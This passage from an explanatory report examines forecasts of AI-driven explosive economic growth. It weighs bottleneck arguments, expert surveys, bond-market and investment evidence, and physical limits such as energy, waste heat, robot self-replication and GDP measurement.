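Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate input whose numbers grow with investment. This would matter only if digital workers improved or multiplied faster than other machines, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any automated task. Finally, he proposes letting people and machines work together on a task, so that better AI would also make people more productive at the bottlenecks. He acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

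Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, disputes the assumed pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti's sector data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The blogger expects robots to do general labor as well as a typical person by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. By then, growth would be limited by things like energy and no longer by the difficulty of replacing people.

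The evidence for that date is weak. It is mainly AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks, which the blogger assumes will carry over to physical ones. But the blogger is right to focus on the pace of automation. Suppose automated tasks cost almost nothing and displaced workers move to the rest. For output per person to grow 30 percent a year, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks each year with an elasticity of 0.3, or 12 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. Those rates are roughly seven to ten times the 1.7 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti measured.

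Several models show that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks, but none of them shows that automation will be that fast. These models include GATE, the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, and Jones and Tonetti's own simulation based on the computer industry.

Even if some tasks are always left to people, a large temporary boom is possible. If machines went from doing 81 percent of tasks to 97 percent and became practically free, Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that output per person would rise about 18-fold. That equals eleven years of growth at 30 percent a year, or a century at an average of 2.9 percent.

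### Bottlenecks that machines would also face

Even replacing every worker with machines might not cause an explosion in output. Benjamin Jones argues that many kinds of output don't increase much when one adds machines. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but more of them would not get anyone across town faster and could make traffic worse. A large improvement would take a new kind of transport, which someone would first have to invent. Research can also have bottlenecks, because deciding between competing theories requires new data. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people or machines to build one.

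He also doubts that an economy could replace its equipment fast enough to grow 30 percent a year, a rate that would raise output per person about 700-fold in 25 years. Replacing stables with airports took several generations. The owners of whatever became obsolete would fight the change, as would doctors, lawyers and government employees. Many countries still don't make good use of technology that already exists.

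Davidson replied that very large gains might not require new infrastructure. Average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, while some people consume more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth. AI could also provide almost unlimited expert medical advice, teaching and legal help, and guide less skilled workers through physical jobs.

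Jones answered that poor countries lag behind for reasons such as corruption and weak property rights, which AI would not obviously fix, and that the price of expert services would fall as they became plentiful. The second answer is stronger, because a millionaire also spends money on large houses, good locations and other people's time, which expert advice does not supply. Davidson accepted that services alone would eventually run into bottlenecks, but thought AI might by then be able to provide other things people value, such as much longer lives.

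By the end, Jones and Davidson disagreed less than they had at the start. Jones still found sustained growth of 30 percent a year very extreme, since a century of it would multiply income about 250 billion times, but he considered a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible. Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less likely the longer it is supposed to last. Jones does not think all of AI's effects will be small. In *AI in Research & Development*, he argues that changing the rate of innovation could be its most important economic effect.

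### Observations that would tell the two sides apart

The share of income going to computing power is one useful indicator. If AI substitutes easily for other inputs, this share should rise and keep rising as computing power gets cheaper. If bottlenecks dominate, it should eventually fall, as it has since 2000. A few years of increase would not show that AI substitutes easily, because the share also rose during the internet boom.

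Wages offer another test. If people remain the bottleneck, pay should rise fastest in the jobs machines can't do, such as elderly care and electrical repairs, and those jobs should take a growing share of spending. If robots can do them too, the price of that work should fall and capital's share of income should rise.

The most direct test would be to repeat Jones and Tonetti's count of automated tasks with people checking the answers. If machines took over 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year, that would match the historical pace, while 10 percent or more would be clearly faster. Physical tasks would be the most informative, because most economists who stress bottlenecks already accept that AI may improve quickly at computer work. Higher scores on cognitive tests therefore do little to show which view is right.

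Actual growth should soon begin to test these forecasts. If machines throughout the economy improve as computers have, American growth should pass 6 percent by 2030, and Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by 2040. Growth still near 2 percent in 2040 would be strong evidence against both forecasts. It would not rule out a later explosion, because in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation an economy heading for one looks normal until about 2100.

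## What economists forecast and what the data show so far

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points. They differ on how capable AI will become, how much a given level of capability will raise output, and how fast companies will adopt it. Surveys, bond prices, corporate spending and economic statistics provide some evidence, but so far they rule out very little.

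### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) present the full results in a working paper with the same title.

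Respondents estimated how likely each description of AI was to best match the world in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete programming tasks that take a person five days and can run a laboratory with some supervision, and robots can do basic household tasks. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent, a total of 61 percent. The total was 62 percent for AI experts, 59 percent for the public and 55 percent for the skilled forecasters.

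Even so, the median respondent in every group expects American growth of only 2.5 percent a year in 2030, half a point above the usual official and private forecasts. If the rapid scenario comes true, the median economist expects 3.5 percent, which would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent would. Karger and colleagues give about 4 percent for experts as a whole. Under the rapid scenario, economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 is 1 to 7 percent, far below explosive growth of 30 percent.

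The rapid scenario comes close to the full automation that makes output explode in many growth models, so these economists evidently doubt that the models apply. Some pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited the time it takes to build power plants and data centers, an aging population, trade wars, and the lack of precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect 3.5 percent growth in 2050, because companies would by then have had twenty years to install robots that already outperform their workers.

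Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement among experts comes from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI will progress. Better AI systems alone are therefore unlikely to bring the forecasts together.

### How Acemoglu gets less than 2 percent

Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years in total, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The estimate rests on a standard rule for adding up small improvements:

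productivity gain = share of output that AI affects × average cost saving on that output

Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect about 5 percent of the economy's tasks, so a productivity gain of 0.71 percent implies an average cost saving of about 14 percent on those tasks. Higher productivity also attracts investment, so GDP rises by more than productivity does, but by somewhat less than 1.6 percent.

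The 5 percent share matters most. If the cost saving doubled, the productivity gain would still be only 1.4 percent. Even if AI did all the affected work for nothing, output would rise by 5 to 11 percent, according to the bottleneck formula from the previous section with an elasticity of 0.5. But if AI affected half of output and the saving stayed at 14 percent, the gain would be 7 percent, ten times Acemoglu's figure.

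Acemoglu keeps the share low by separating easy tasks from hard ones. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between actions and results. Success at hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, depends on context and may not be obvious for years. He argues that AI can learn hard tasks only by imitating people, so it will perform them about as well as an average person. Anton Korinek instead treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI steadily becoming able to do harder tasks.

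The calculation is reasonable for AI that makes a limited set of office tasks cheaper, but it has no term for AI that speeds up research. It also depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do in ten years, so someone who expects AI to master hard tasks could accept the rule and still get a very different answer.

### Three scenarios to 2030

Anthropic's research institute published growth scenarios by Korinek and colleagues in September 2026. The scenarios describe the United States at the start of 2030, when growth without AI would be 2 percent. Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. Some of their data on AI use come from conversations with Anthropic's Claude models.

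| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Economy-wide productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

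The modest scenario has almost the same productivity gain as Acemoglu's estimate, though the gain arrives sooner. The extreme scenario combines wider use of AI with a larger gain on each task. It puts GDP 32 percent higher than without AI, but that figure also depends on how easily companies can add capital such as equipment. The increase would be 21 percent if capital were much harder to expand than Korinek and colleagues assume, and 43 percent if companies could get as much as they wanted at the usual return.

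The model leaves out robots and, as its builders acknowledge, important feedback between research and automation. Faster research therefore adds well under 1 percent to productivity even in the extreme scenario, a figure the builders consider a likely lower bound. The model also leaves out financial crises and reduced spending by people who lose their jobs, both of which could lower growth.

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public directly about growth, the forecast was 2.5 percent. The samples and dates differ, but the gap is large. Either people underestimate how much growth their own expectations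 of AI imply, or the model overestimates how much AI use raises output. Karger and colleagues found the same disagreement among experts.

### What interest rates imply

Bond prices reflect the expectations of people with money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none, so borrowers would have to offer more. In the simplest models,

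real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per person + annual risk of extinction

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, a certain rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise the interest rate by 28 points.

In a paper comparing yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years, Chow and colleagues found that higher yields tended to come before faster growth. The periods overlap, so the charts contain fewer independent observations than they appear to, but survey data from 89 countries gave similar results. In the online post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or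 markets were badly underestimating it.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the yield on 30-year inflation-linked American government bonds was 2.7 percent by 2026. The yield would be far higher if investors confidently expected explosive growth, but they may still see a moderate chance of it. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that, when the bond pays out in 30 years, they will be either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. The bond is then worth 10 percent less to them, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.4 percentage points, an effect that would be hard to detect. A 50 percent chance would raise the yield by about 2.4 points. Today's yield is hard to reconcile with a chance that high of an explosion or extinction within 30 years, because it would mean that the yield without AI would be only about 0.3 percent.

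Real interest rates have risen since 2020, but AI doesn't seem to be the main reason. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) study the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail after temporary disturbances pass. Many estimates of this rate for the United States have risen by about one percentage point. They found that four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points across the three-day periods around AI news. News about government deficits accounted for roughly a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

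Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found a similar pattern around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

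The most direct interpretation is that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, but Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains from AI may go mainly to people who own shares, leaving the savers who buy safe bonds worse off and more eager to save. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

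A Reuters columnist suggested the opposite effect, that long-term bond markets may finally be adjusting to AI investment, which increases the demand for capital. However, Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that yields on inflation-linked bonds also jumped after the announcement of new American tariffs and the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Because such shocks also raise yields, it is risky to treat any single rise as a forecast about AI. Low interest rates are still some evidence that investors don't confidently expect an explosion in output, though Maresca's model weakens that evidence.

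### What AI investment implies

Companies building AI infrastructure are making a much more optimistic bet. Wachter and Wachter compiled capital spending figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The figures include some spending unrelated to AI.

| Year | Capital spending (billions) | As a share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 | 1.2% |
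| 2026 (forecast) | $755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 | 3.4% |

The shares are approximate because the companies also invest abroad. The 2026 forecast is well above the late-1990s peak in telecommunications investment, which was about 1.5 percent of GDP. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate, because none of the companies had issued formal guidance for that year.

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to break even. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced what had worn out, which puts the original stock at $620 billion. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. If productivity and the desired capital stock both rise by a factor x, the companies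 have to buy the extra capital and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. This gives

x = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 = 2.7

The investment makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold. That sector was about 3 percent of the economy, so the rise would add 5.4 percent to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

Wachter and Wachter also consider further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. One more jump would bring the total gain in GDP to 19.7 percent, and two would bring it to 58.2 percent. They call the last case "singularity", although output stays finite. These larger figures are weak evidence of what companies believe, because Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent probability to represent maximum uncertainty and did not estimate it from spending.

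The 5.4 percent figure is better supported, but it measures what would justify the investment, not what AI has achieved. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the overbuilding of fiber-optic networks in the 1990s. Each company may also be investing as if it will win a market that they cannot all win. But if the companies expect to do better than break even, the same spending would imply a larger productivity gain.

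These companies' optimism may be consistent with a calm bond market. In Wachter and Wachter's model, faster expected growth raises interest rates, but greater uncertainty makes people save more, which lowers them. If people are moderately averse to risk, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, even when AI comes to dominate the economy and expected growth is about 7 percent a year.

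### What the statistics show so far

American GDP was 2.2 percent higher in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of that growth, according to figures that Wachter and Wachter cite, and without it corporate investment in equipment would have fallen. With the labor force growing by roughly 0.4 percent a year, output per worker was rising by about 1.8 percent, close to its average since 1820.

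Even the contribution of investment is easy to overstate. When an American company buys imported chips, investment and imports rise by the same amount, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI-related investment gave an outsized boost to demand in the first three quarters of 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth. Building data centers also counts toward GDP even if no one later finds a profitable use for them.

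A better sign of a coming explosion would be AI or computers replacing other inputs throughout the economy. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus built a growth model to test whether the world was approaching an economic singularity. In the model, if information technology can easily replace other inputs, its falling price should increase its share of investment and income, increase capital's overall share of income, and speed up productivity growth. Most of these predictions did not match the data, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

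One of these signs, investment, has since risen sharply. The five companies' spending equaled 3.3 percent of American private investment in 2022 and 7.1 percent in 2025, and it should reach nearly 14 percent in 2026. The other signs have not appeared. Growth in output per worker looks ordinary, and the share of income going to computers was lower in 2023 than in the late 1990s. Investment is the least reliable of the signs because it would also rise in a bubble. A lasting rise in computers' share of income would be more convincing, since it would mean customers were paying for what the new equipment produced.

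AI adoption is still at an early stage. Korinek and colleagues report that 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. These firms tended to be larger and employed 32 percent of workers. But a firm that uses AI for some tasks may do most of its work without it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI had a significant role in tasks making up 14 percent of work, and that people used it about one in ten times they did those tasks. AI therefore helped with about 1.4 percent of all work by mid-2026. Their estimates of the gain on each task imply that AI has so far raised productivity across the economy by 0.25 to 0.4 percent.

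An effect that small would be indistinguishable from the economy's ordinary ups and downs. It is also too early to tell from the statistics which scenario is more likely, because all three start from the same level of AI use in 2026 and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027.

### How large a change would settle it

The growth rate varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so a small lasting increase takes a long time to detect. The standard deviation of annual American growth is roughly 2 percentage points. If each year's variation were independent, an increase of D points would take about (4/D)² years to reach two standard errors, a common statistical threshold. The table applies this formula to the forecasts, starting from growth of 2 percent.

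| Forecast | Growth rate | Years needed to detect the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% | 100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median | 2.5% | 64 |
| Wachter and Wachter, no further jumps | 2.8% | 25 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists' rapid scenario | 3.5% | 7 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.4% | 2 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15.4% | 1 |

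GDP statistics will never clearly confirm a forecast as small as Acemoglu's, but they could quickly refute it. The fastest annual growth in the United States during the 1990s technology boom was 4.7 percent, in 1999. Two consecutive years of growth above 5 percent that did not follow a recession would be strong evidence that AI's effect was much larger than he expects. Economists would also have to check that the growth did not come mostly from building data centers. If AI were raising productivity, output per worker should also grow faster in industries that use AI but don't build it.

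Even 5 percent growth would not show that output was going to explode. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, the economy reaches that rate with AI helping with 12 percent of tasks, without robots and with hardly any effect on research. An explosion would require the growth rate to keep rising after the first office tasks had been automated.

Some evidence on that could arrive before the GDP figures. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether adoption spreads from technology and finance to heavily regulated industries such as health care, and whether research output starts to rise with spending on computing instead of with the number of researchers. In May 2026, it found no clear rise in patents per researcher and no reduction in the time it takes to get a drug approved. Both measures respond slowly, since an idea AI produced in 2026 could take years to become a patent and a decade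 to become a medicine.

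## How large a finite explosion could be

Output could not become infinite, because building things takes time, Earth receives a limited amount of sunlight, and the energy people use ends up as heat. But these limits leave room for a physical economy hundreds of times larger than today's, and a far larger one if it expands into space.

### From infinity to very large numbers

Roodman writes that his model would in practice produce "really big numbers" instead of infinity, because real inventions take time to spread. His extrapolated line gives an idea of their size in 1990 dollars.

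| Date | World output | Multiple of 2019 output |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (actual) | $73.6 trillion | 1 |
| 2037 | $500 trillion | 7 |
| Start of 2046 | $30.7 quadrillion | 417 |
| Eleven months later | $1.9 quintillion | 26,000 |

(A quadrillion is a thousand trillion, and a quintillion is a million trillion.)

The world economy has grown much more slowly since 2019 than this line implies, so its dates are too early. The line's shape is more informative. Output grows 61-fold in the nine years before 2046 and by about the same factor in the next 11 months, so almost all of the increase comes at the end.

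Johansen and Sornette, whose reading of singularities Roodman adopts, compare the change of regime to a phase transition. Water on a stove gets steadily hotter until it boils, then stops getting hotter even with the stove still on. Nobody could predict this just from temperature readings taken before the water boiled. The comparison is a good reason to expect growth to change before a singularity, but it can't be used to predict what will change or when. The supply of energy does at least set a calculable limit.

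### The energy ceiling

About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of Earth's atmosphere (a terawatt is a trillion watts). That is about 9,000 times the roughly 19 or 20 terawatts people use.

Other estimates are close. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* compares 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly the amount Earth does not reflect, with 23 terawatts of heat from human activity, a ratio of about 5,200. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put human energy use at about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, a ratio of about 10,000.

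The choice between a ratio of 5,200 and one of 10,000 hardly matters, because the first allows 12.3 doublings and the second 13.3. If energy use kept pace with output, growth of 30 percent a year would reach the ceiling in 33 to 35 years, and growth of 3 percent a year would reach it in about 300.

Roodman's curve passes the energy ceiling in October 2046 with any of the three ratios. Output would by then be doubling about every 25 days. Roodman accepts that his projection "collides with the laws of physics", but it does so only two or three months before the singularity. The energy ceiling alone does almost nothing to slow growth before then.

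### Waste heat and space for panels

Heat would probably become a problem for an economy on Earth well below that ceiling. Nearly all the energy people use turns into heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The table uses that rule and the figures of 23 and 120,000 terawatts. It ignores feedbacks, such as extra water vapor, and any warming from greenhouse gases.

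| Energy use, as a multiple of today's | Heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years to reach it at 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.1 °C | 9 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 1.4 °C | 18 |
| 1,000 | 19% | 13 °C | 26 |
| 5,200 | 100% | 55 °C | 33 |

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grows by about 1 percent a year, whether the energy comes from a star or from the planet itself. This is consistent with the table, where growth of 1 percent takes 860 years to reach the last row.

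Solar panels on the ground add much less heat than nuclear power, fossil fuels or power beamed down from space, because Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight they capture anyway. But they need a lot of room. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts would supply 100 times today's energy. That assumes 500 watts of sunlight per square meter and panels that convert more than half of it. With the planet's average of about 235 watts and today's efficiency of about 20 percent, the same supply would take about 14 percent of the oceans.

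In *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates that covering all land with solar panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 260 times today's energy use. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, it would reach that level in 21 years. Without expansion into space, a few hundred times today's energy use is therefore a more realistic limit than 9,000 times.

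Minerals look less restrictive than energy, although depleting natural resources could also make an economy collapse. With current methods, MacAskill and Moorhouse's hundredfold expansion of solar power would need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the estimated reserves and resources. But Binder's lighter design uses about a sixth as much copper per watt, and miners could extract copper from lower-grade ores.

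### Getting more from each unit of energy

Output could keep growing after energy use stopped growing if people got more value from each unit of energy, but many physical processes have little room to improve. *Macroeconomic dynamics* estimates that people waste about two-thirds of the energy they use, so eliminating all waste would triple the useful supply. That would support about four years of growth at 30 percent a year. Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* reports that refrigerators are within a factor of three of their theoretical limit. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminum plants use about twice the theoretical minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that.

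However, much of what people value takes little energy. A better medicine may take no more energy to make than a worse one. How much output can grow without more energy is therefore partly an economic question, and estimates differ widely. Physics Today's *Thermodynamics of economic growth* reports that in mainstream calculations, 1 percent more energy raises output in rich countries by only about 0.05 percent, while Reiner Kümmel, Robert Ayres and others get 0.3 to 0.4 percent. If all other inputs grew a thousandfold while energy stayed fixed, output in a Cobb-Douglas function would rise about 700-fold with the mainstream figure and about 90-fold with a figure of 0.35. Both results apply the estimates far beyond the conditions they come from, since a thousand times as many machines could not run on today's energy.

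In *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2015), the atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett argues that efficiency doesn't separate energy use from economic output at all. He ties energy use to the total output the world has ever produced instead of to the current year's output. He finds that between 1970 and 2010, the world used about 7.1 milliwatts for each dollar of accumulated output. This ratio varied by only about 1 percent from year to year while annual output more than tripled.

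Garrett calls his theory unorthodox, and forty years of fairly steady growth are a weak test of whether it would hold during an explosion in output. But even if he is right, the ceiling on output would be higher than the simple calculation suggests. At steady growth of 3 percent, accumulated output equals about 33 years of current output, and at 30 percent it equals about 3.3 years. Moving from 3 to 30 percent growth would therefore let annual output rise tenfold relative to energy use before the two grew in step again.

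*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) combines a growth model with a physical model of waste heat. Depending on which plausible assumptions are used, heat limits growth within a few hundred years or never. Faster population growth can postpone the limit by increasing innovation, but so can slower population growth, by reducing demand. This range is so wide that we can infer little about the final size of an economy from physics alone. The paper models ordinary growth, and explosive growth would reach any such limit within decades.

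### How fast robots could build robots

If machines did all the work, production could grow as fast as factories, robots and power plants could copy themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates its speed from American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, replaces workers with robots and chips, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand.

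The last column of the table shows how long each pace would take to use up the 13 doublings below the energy ceiling.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Doubling time | Time for 13 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | Factories need two years to copy themselves, and three-quarters of them do so | 2.5 years | 32 years |
| Binder, no fossil fuels | Solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs | 1.5 to 2 years | 20 to 26 years |
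| Binder, half of output reinvested | American production methods of 2017 | 20 months | 22 years |
| Binder, all output reinvested | American production methods of 2017 | About 1 year | 13 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robots | A $100,000 robot does work worth $250,000 a year | Under 6 months | 6.5 years |
| Binder, solar power only | Thin panels built to last one year | 10 days to a month | 4 to 13 months |

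The slowest estimate corresponds to growth of 32 percent a year, so growth in physical output would pass the 30 percent mark in every row. Growth depends heavily on the share of output that people reinvest. In the earlier arithmetic for machine workers costing $30,000 each, investing a quarter of output gave growth of 18 percent. With half invested, the same formula gives 42 percent, which doubles output in about 24 months. With all of it invested, growth is 88 percent and output doubles in about 13 months. These figures are close to Binder's, partly by luck, because he assumes robots that work around the clock and each replace several people.

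Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder's *AI industrial takeoff part 1* argues that they would save much more if machines could multiply, because the return on saving would be very high. In a standard model of saving, the best share of output to reinvest is roughly 1/θ, where θ is the same parameter as in the earlier formula for interest rates. Estimates of θ between 1 and 2 imply reinvesting between half and all of output. Competition between countries could also push the share up.

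The solar estimate depends on energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. A system cannot double in less than 0.69 times its payback time, even if all its power goes into building more of itself. Binder puts the payback time of current solar technology at about 1.6 years, so doubling takes at least 13 months. His lightweight design would have a payback time of about ten days, and could double in about 16 days once factories and construction delays are included. But that estimate covers only the power system, and he acknowledges that robots and chips might take longer to make.

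MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that peak doubling times could be days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. A reader commenting online on *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 Forethought study by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, proposed building biological robots to take advantage of such speeds. Fruit flies are weak evidence for such short doubling times, because they eat ready-made nutrients, while a factory has to make metals, motors and computer chips from rock.

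Chips may be the most serious bottleneck. One of Binder's readers objected that chip manufacturing is so complex and slow to expand that it might limit overall growth, if not at first then perhaps after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more factories at once can compensate for long construction times. He conceded that his tables might obscure the problem by including chip manufacturing in a larger industry.

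Another reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. Others answered that countries could keep expanding for an arms race, or to remake the world to fit an ideology. The reader agreed that this was possible but didn't consider it a normal extension of today's economy. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary wants could support three or four doublings of output. A thousandfold expansion would need some other purpose, and these calculations don't show that anyone would have one.

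The person who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That fairly summarizes all these estimates, since each assumes that machines can do the necessary work. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Karnofsky started the project behind Binder's series and Davidson commented on it.

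A speed limit of this kind would keep output on Roodman's line from becoming infinite, but output would reach the energy ceiling only about five years later. On that line, output starts doubling faster than once a year in 2044, when it is 77 times its 2019 level. If time lags then held it to one doubling a year, it would reach the ceiling in 2051 instead of 2046.

### Expansion into space

Industry in space could use far more energy without heating Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing 0.1 percent of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would raise energy use more than a billionfold. A billionfold increase is 30 doublings, which would take 79 years at 30 percent growth.

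Beyond the solar system, distance slows growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space an economy can reach grows at most with the cube of time. The growth rate of that volume is 3/t, where t is the number of years since the expansion began, so it is 3 percent a year after 100 years and 0.3 percent after 1,000. If output depended on the amount of matter and energy within reach, it could keep growing for a very long time, but not exponentially.

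Karnofsky uses the size of the galaxy to argue that even today's growth can't last. Ten thousand years of 2 percent growth would multiply output by 10^86. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^16 economies the size of today's. Growth could continue for longer if the same materials were used to make more valuable things, such as a better medicine or a better film, but it is hard to believe that a single atom could ever support even one economy the size of today's.

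The argument shows that growth of 2 percent a year is temporary, even though it seems normal to people who have known nothing else. Growth could end by gradually slowing down, so the argument doesn't make an explosion more likely. It also doesn't imply that growth must end soon, since at 2 percent a year output would take about 460 years to increase 9,000-fold.

### The likely shape of an explosion

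Growth would probably start slowly even if AI could suddenly do every job. Binder's simulation begins with today's economy, which has few robots and a shortage of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation doubles after about four years and again after another two. Total production takes several years to double. Growth then approaches a peak rate set by how fast factories and power plants can copy themselves. Once land, heat or other limits become important, output levels off or grows more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a "very high plateau".

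How much richer the world became would depend on the peak growth rate and how long it lasted. The table shows output as a multiple of today's.

| Annual growth | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 percent | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 percent | 13.8 | 190 |
| 100 percent | 1,024 | About 1 million |

Twenty years of 10 percent growth would leave output far below every physical limit. Twenty years of 30 percent growth would come close to the 260-fold limit set by covering all land with solar panels, if energy use grew as fast as output. Output could not double every year for twenty years on Earth unless it grew almost independently of energy use.

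The fast phase could end with little warning. At 30 percent growth, an economy that has used 1 percent of the available energy is less than 18 years from the limit, and one that has used half is 2.6 years from it.

### Why GDP may measure this badly

GDP and GWP weight products by their prices, and an industrial explosion would change prices enormously. Binder therefore forecasts physical output and does not try to convert it to GDP.

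Suppose people spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on services that only other people can provide. Robots then raise the output of goods a thousandfold, while services stay the same. Goods become a thousand times cheaper relative to services, so people still spend half their income on each. Total output has risen about 500-fold when measured at the old prices, but has only doubled at the new ones. If statisticians update the prices every year and link the results, as many statistical agencies do, output rises about 32-fold.

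All three answers are arithmetically correct. The linked figure would be even lower if people had less use for the extra goods. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between goods and services, spending would shift to services, and measured output would only double. Over ten years, that is growth of about 7 percent a year. Factories could therefore produce a thousand times as much without GWP growth ever reaching 30 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that Baumol's cost disease could hold down GDP while physical production soared.

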